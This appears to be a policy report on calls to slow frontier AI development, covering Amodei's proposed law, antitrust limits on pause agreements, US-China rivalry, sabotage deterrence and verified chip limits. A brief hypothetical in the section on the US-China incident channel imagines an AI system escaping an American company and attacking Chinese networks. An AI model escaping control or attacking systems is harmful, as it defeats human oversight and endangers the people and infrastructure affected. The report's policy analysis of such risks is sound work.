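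He called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

Both assessments can be right, because Amodei compared the delay with Anthropic's lead, while the forecasters asked when the world would face the danger. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and so does its rivals' work. A company that waits alone may therefore lose much of its lead while delaying the danger very little. Askell and colleagues say this risk discourages cooperation.

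Gan's figures allow a rough comparison between slowing down alone and slowing down together. When the three developers are racing, the cumulative hazard falls by about 0.083 for each month they all add to the takeoff. If all three took six weeks longer, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 72%, compared with about 74% if only one did. Postponing a single training run by six weeks probably has a smaller effect, since it doesn't delay everything else by the same amount.

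One company's slowdown might matter more if it persuaded others to slow down too. But in Gan's baseline, when one developer slows down a little, the other two don't respond. If winning were worth less, they would speed up slightly. They slow down only if the first developer slows down a lot.

Google's conduct that autumn gave little sign of a joint slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had welcomed Amodei's essay. But Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Companies must train models well before releasing them, so release dates are poor evidence of how fast either company was working on the next generation.

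By then, Amodei wanted a law. Diario TI reports his argument that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that refuses to take part could endanger the public. His proposal, which applies only to frontier companies, has five main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
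- Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models, and regulators could block dangerous training, internal use or releases.
- All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds.

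The waiting period comes closest to a common rule on speed. It would prevent a company from using its newest model immediately to gain an advantage over a rival that waits. It also targets the use of AI to build stronger AI, which is the process Amodei worries about most. But unlike Gan's common rule, it wouldn't limit how much computing power a company used for capability research during the wait, so the company could continue that research with older models and human researchers.

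### What antitrust law allows

A law would also avoid a problem that companies face if they try to agree on a pause themselves. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement. The paper was prompted by an Anthropic Institute essay that raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by whether they harm competition more than they help it, a test called the "rule of reason". A company that slows down by itself doesn't make an agreement, and competitors may generally lobby the government together for stricter rules. Companies take on legal risk when they promise each other to train or release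 models later. Customers could argue that such a promise restricts output and deprives them of better products.

Good intentions may not be a defence. A society of professional engineers barred its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't justify the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended a pause by arguing that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar claim.

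The government has also objected to agreements about the speed of research. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. The alleged conspiracy looks worse than an AI slowdown would, because it held back a technology that protected the public. But the case shows that a court may have to decide whether companies are slowing down for the public's sake or for their own.

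Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to the development of standards. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. Competitors who meet to discuss testing could easily start discussing release dates or prices.

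Gan favours treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that the model can't be used to prove that an exemption would be harmless. The model doesn't include prices, so it doesn't show what customers would lose.

A waiting period set by Congress would bind each company separately, so the companies would not need to promise each other anything, and a regulator could punish any that cheated. The five factors also support this approach, because private promises can increase trust, but a penalty reduces the advantage of cheating. However, the companies would first have to persuade a government that has so far preferred speed.

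### Who gains from a slowdown

The companies that ask for regulation would also help to shape it. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who says that regulation for companies with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

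Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, so its direct costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. This only partly answers the charge, because a start-up that grew strong enough to challenge them would then come under the rules, while the established companies would already have the staff and experience to comply.

Rules that kept out newcomers might make AI safer, since extra competitors usually raise the risk in race models. In Gan's example, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. The same law could protect the public and enrich the incumbents, so evidence of self-interest doesn't settle whether it is a good law.

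Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Some features of the proposal would spread power more widely, such as letting states set stricter rules than the federal government and letting licensed private organisations carry out tests. But an agency able to block a company's training runs would still have enormous influence over it, and officials might use that influence for political ends. Stronger rights of appeal would reduce this danger but slow decisions in an emergency.

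Another suspicion is that Anthropic had a financial motive. It had already submitted a draft filing for a share sale when Amodei published his September essay, and its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough.

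The share filing is some evidence that the delay was real. On 26 October, before the sale, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month, and listed safety measures among the things that could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Making a false statement to investors would be legally risky, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing also shows that the November announcement wasn't entirely new.

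The delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from Amodei's essay. But if investors welcome a six-week delay, a company interested only in profit might announce one too. A longer delay that let a rival overtake Anthropic would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

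Marketing by Anthropic also can't easily explain why people at OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the July petition. They may have had their own commercial reasons, but they were supporting an idea a competitor was promoting.

Other critics object that a slowdown would delay AI's benefits. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, argue that advances in AI could bring cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Competition also lowers prices and gives customers somewhere else to go if one company treats them badly.

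Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it lowers the risk. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. If developers delayed by a year, a million people would die who could have been saved, so the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 8,000 to be worthwhile. That would be easy to achieve if developers spent the year learning to control their models. But if the delay only changed which company was ahead, it might not lower the risk at all.

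Fist and Khan therefore recommend preparing to slow down before deciding whether to do so. They want the United States to take measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Their proposal is close to what the petitioners requested, and it keeps a slowdown possible while giving up much less than an immediate one would.

ChinaTalk also discusses product liability as an alternative, which would make developers pay for the damage their systems cause. That would reduce the advantage of carelessness without limiting how fast companies develop AI. Askell and colleagues identify its main weakness, which is that the damage could exceed what a company is able to pay, and courts may be unable to enforce a judgment after a catastrophe. Liability could still deter smaller failures, and Amodei's proposal would leave companies liable.

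Other critics think pacing doesn't go nearly far enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts the strategy of leading by example. He argues that to lead a race to the top on safety, Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, which encourages other developers to do the same. He considers even the leading safety practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think they justify the race to superintelligence.

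Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's reply to the November essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei agrees that laws are needed but considers a ban or a pause infeasible and undesirable. His first reason is that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

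## Competition between states

Amodei wants American developers to slow down and also to stay ahead of China. A slowdown that Chinese developers don't join shrinks the American lead and has to end before they catch up, so an agreement among American companies alone can only be temporary. Rivalry with China also makes the US government less willing to give these companies the legal help they might need to slow down together. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that China would benefit most and that new "guardrails" could undermine the American lead, as NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* reports.

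### The case for a lead

The argument for racing starts from how much power AI might give a state. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" in its data centres, which could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing and intelligence gathering. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing a Second World War army.

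Amodei also fears that AI could make repression permanent, so he thinks it matters a great deal whether democracies lead. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally all eventually would.

A lead could also make AI safer. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment at the most dangerous stage, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He argued that a country without a lead would have no time for the extra work.

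Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question several steps in this argument, including whether a lead would be decisive. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures a state could take to protect its nuclear weapons. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

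A decisive lead in AI is more dangerous to pursue, because a state that expects to be helpless in three years has a reason to attack now. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues say Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then pressure or disarm it with acceptable losses.

They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Amodei shares this concern, and wants to ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States and stop the government from buying data on Americans in bulk.

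### How much time a lead can buy

In September, Trump said the United States led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Even a two-year lead is shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison, but it could still leave time for safety work.

Suppose American developers have a 12-month lead and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If American developers slow to a fraction g of full speed, Chinese developers catch up after 12/(1 − g) months.

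| American pace | China draws level after | American progress by then | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 12 months | None | 12 months |
| Half speed | 24 months | 12 months' worth | 12 months |
| 80% of full speed | 60 months | 48 months' worth | 12 months |

The time American developers gain by slowing down equals their lead over Chinese developers, however they use it, unless Chinese developers depend on copying American methods. The time gained could then be longer, because slower American progress would slow Chinese progress too. Spying therefore shortens the lead, but it also makes Chinese progress depend more on American progress.

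A single company can't use its country's whole lead in AI to slow down. An American company that paused for a year would fall behind its American rivals long before China caught up. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, telling worried companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Companies don't need permission to slow down alone, but using the whole national lead would require a common rule for all American developers.

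The government would also have to be willing to use the lead for safety. Trump told reporters after meeting President Xi Jinping that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. If nobody slows down, the lead gives researchers no extra time for safety, and rushing to extend it may leave them less time than they would otherwise have had.

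Export controls can extend a state's lead by slowing its rival, without speeding up its own development. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that powerful AI would probably arrive within those years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He saw no reason to help China's AI industry during that period.

Critics of the controls point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a strong model in early 2025 with relatively few chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded that March, Amodei answered that more chips always produce a better model, even as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. He also said that smugglers had supplied some of DeepSeek's chips.

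He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability was falling by a factor of four each year, while spending on models was rising about tenfold. By a rough calculation from these rates, a developer with a quarter of its rival's computing power would need about a year to match the rival's present model if both budgets stayed the same, and less than five months if both grew tenfold each year. A chip shortage therefore delays a developer longer when spending isn't rising rapidly, which is a reason to combine export controls with a slowdown. Amodei's September plan includes both, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

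American policy has been less consistent. The government restricts sales of advanced chips to China but has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence. Amodei wants Congress to tighten the controls and supports two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race could help to start one. The assurance game from the start of the report shows how this might happen. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 60% chance that the United States will take care. On average, taking care is then worth 1.8 points to China and rushing is worth 1.6. If an American speech lowers their estimate to 40%, taking care is worth 1.2 points and rushing 1.4, so China rushes, which gives the United States evidence that it was right to race.

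In the prisoner's dilemma the speech would change nothing, because China would rush anyway.

Talk of competition between states over AI is common in the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing. They don't see the same level of secrecy and technology controls as in the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't obviously talk or act in public as if they want to reach superintelligence first. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe the story, while others may exaggerate the threat. Much of the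 lobbying comes from technology companies, which could gain from policies that favour racing.

This is good evidence against the claim that China has announced a race, but weaker evidence about any secret plans. Chinese companies can also compete hard whatever their government intends. DeepSeek worried Amodei because it was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American developers. An American government deciding how long it could safely slow down would mainly need to know how soon Chinese developers could catch up, whether or not China's leaders think of it as a race.

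Race talk could also shorten that time. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

### What governments have said and agreed

China hasn't endorsed a slowdown either. After Amodei's September essay, its foreign ministry criticised fear-driven calls to curb AI and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". It asked countries to develop AI openly and inclusively. The appeal may be sincere, but a country that is behind and short of chips also has an interest in openness.

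The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk about the risks. In May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they added a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi called there for AI to remain "always under human control". Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

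Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave more detail before a third meeting of the two presidents, held in China in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Afterwards, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.)

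An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, for example, a quick call might persuade China that the American government hadn't ordered the attack. But none of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

Trump has also rejected international rules. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. In the same speech, he said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

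A few days earlier, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and their supply chains. It resembles the chip part of Amodei's coalition. But the signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, and ANI did not report any common safety rules for AI models.

Britain is one of the signatories, but it also wants an agreement on safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

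- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham hopes the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, will sign the compact at its November 2027 summit, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for the countries to discuss.

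Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that every country at the British summit, including the United States and China, had signed a joint statement on the risks of AI. Getting signatures may not be the hardest part, because governments can sign a statement about risks without changing what their developers do. The Manchester guardrails go further, especially on outside checks, but they don't limit speed. If they become binding, they will also conflict with Trump's position in Shenzhen.

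### Deterrence by sabotage

States that don't trust each other might still hold back in AI development if each could threaten to wreck the other's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no state would try to gain dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres.

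A rival state can observe large data centres, their power supplies and big purchases of chips. It would have much more trouble seeing what the chips are doing, or whether researchers have found a method that needs fewer of them. Copies of a finished model would survive the destruction of the data centre where it was trained.

The threat works only if the other side believes it. Suppose a state thinks that nuclear war would be ten times as bad as its rival's dominance. Sabotage would succeed half the time and would lead to nuclear war 2% of the time. If q is the chance that the rival's project would bring dominance, attacking is worthwhile when

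0.5q > 0.02 × 10,

or when q is above 40%. A cyberattack with only a 0.2% risk of nuclear war would be worthwhile above 4%, if it were equally likely to succeed.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's AI development. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI systems are clearly improving themselves very fast. By then, there might be little time left to stop them.

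The estimate of q could also be badly wrong. AI is harder to count than missiles, and measurements of its abilities are imprecise, so a state might attack a project that posed no threat. A careful developer would be no safer from sabotage than a careless one, because a rival state would fear its success as well as its mistakes.

### Verified limits on chips and training

States could instead agree to hold back and let each other check that they are doing so. Inspectors could count advanced chips, since only a few factories can make them and a large share come from Taiwan. They could also visit large data centres and examine records of what ran there.

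A state that wanted to cheat could spread its chips across small sites or rent computing power in a third country. It could also claim that a data centre was serving customers when it was training a new model, because the same chips can do both. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint can last even if verification takes a long time to detect cheating, provided the danger is great enough.

Better methods would weaken any fixed limit over time. At the rate of improvement Amodei gave in 2025, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $250 million a year later, about $16 million after three years and about $1 million after five. The limit would have to fall by three quarters every year to block the same models, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware.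 On this view, limits on chips would only delay its development.

A more immediate obstacle is that each state would have to show its rival some of its most sensitive facilities. Asked about sharing with China, Trump said, "I'm not looking to open it up." Inspectors who learned enough to confirm that a training run was within the limit might also learn how to copy it. AI might eventually help by monitoring agreements, but both sides would first have to trust the monitoring system.

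Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits fail. It would improve the chance that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to align it, and neither country would have to slow down or open its data centres. However, developers might use some of the extra safety to go faster, as they do in Gan's model.

### Trust, hostility and belief in the danger

Leaders' attitudes can change what they should do by their own standards, even if the technology stays the same. In the basic race model, a rival's success is worth 1 − e to a state with enmity e. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of finishing first if it races and 60% if it takes care. The risk of disaster, whoever wins, is 30% if it races and 15% if it takes care. Racing is then worth 0.7(1 − 0.1e), and taking care is worth 0.85(1 − 0.4e).

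| Enmity | Value of racing | Value of care |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Racing is better when enmity is above about 0.56. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

This kind of enmity is mostly a judgement about what the rival would do with its power, so personal friendliness may not reduce it. CBS News reports that Trump was unusually warm towards Xi in September but still refused to slow down or share technology. Verified promises about how each country would use powerful AI might reduce enmity more than good relations between presidents.

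Belief in the danger can matter even more than enmity. If a leader thinks the risk of disaster is zero either way, racing is better at any enmity above zero, so even a fairly friendly leader will race. If the leader thinks racing brings a 60% risk and care still brings 15%, care is better even at an enmity of 1, by 0.51 to 0.36, so a hostile leader may not race.

Trump has called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots are not going to take over the world. Burnham told Parliament that the AI Security Institute thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it isn't certain. He has asked the institute to publish the letter in which it briefed him on the risks. The institute's American counterpart has about one eighth of its budget.
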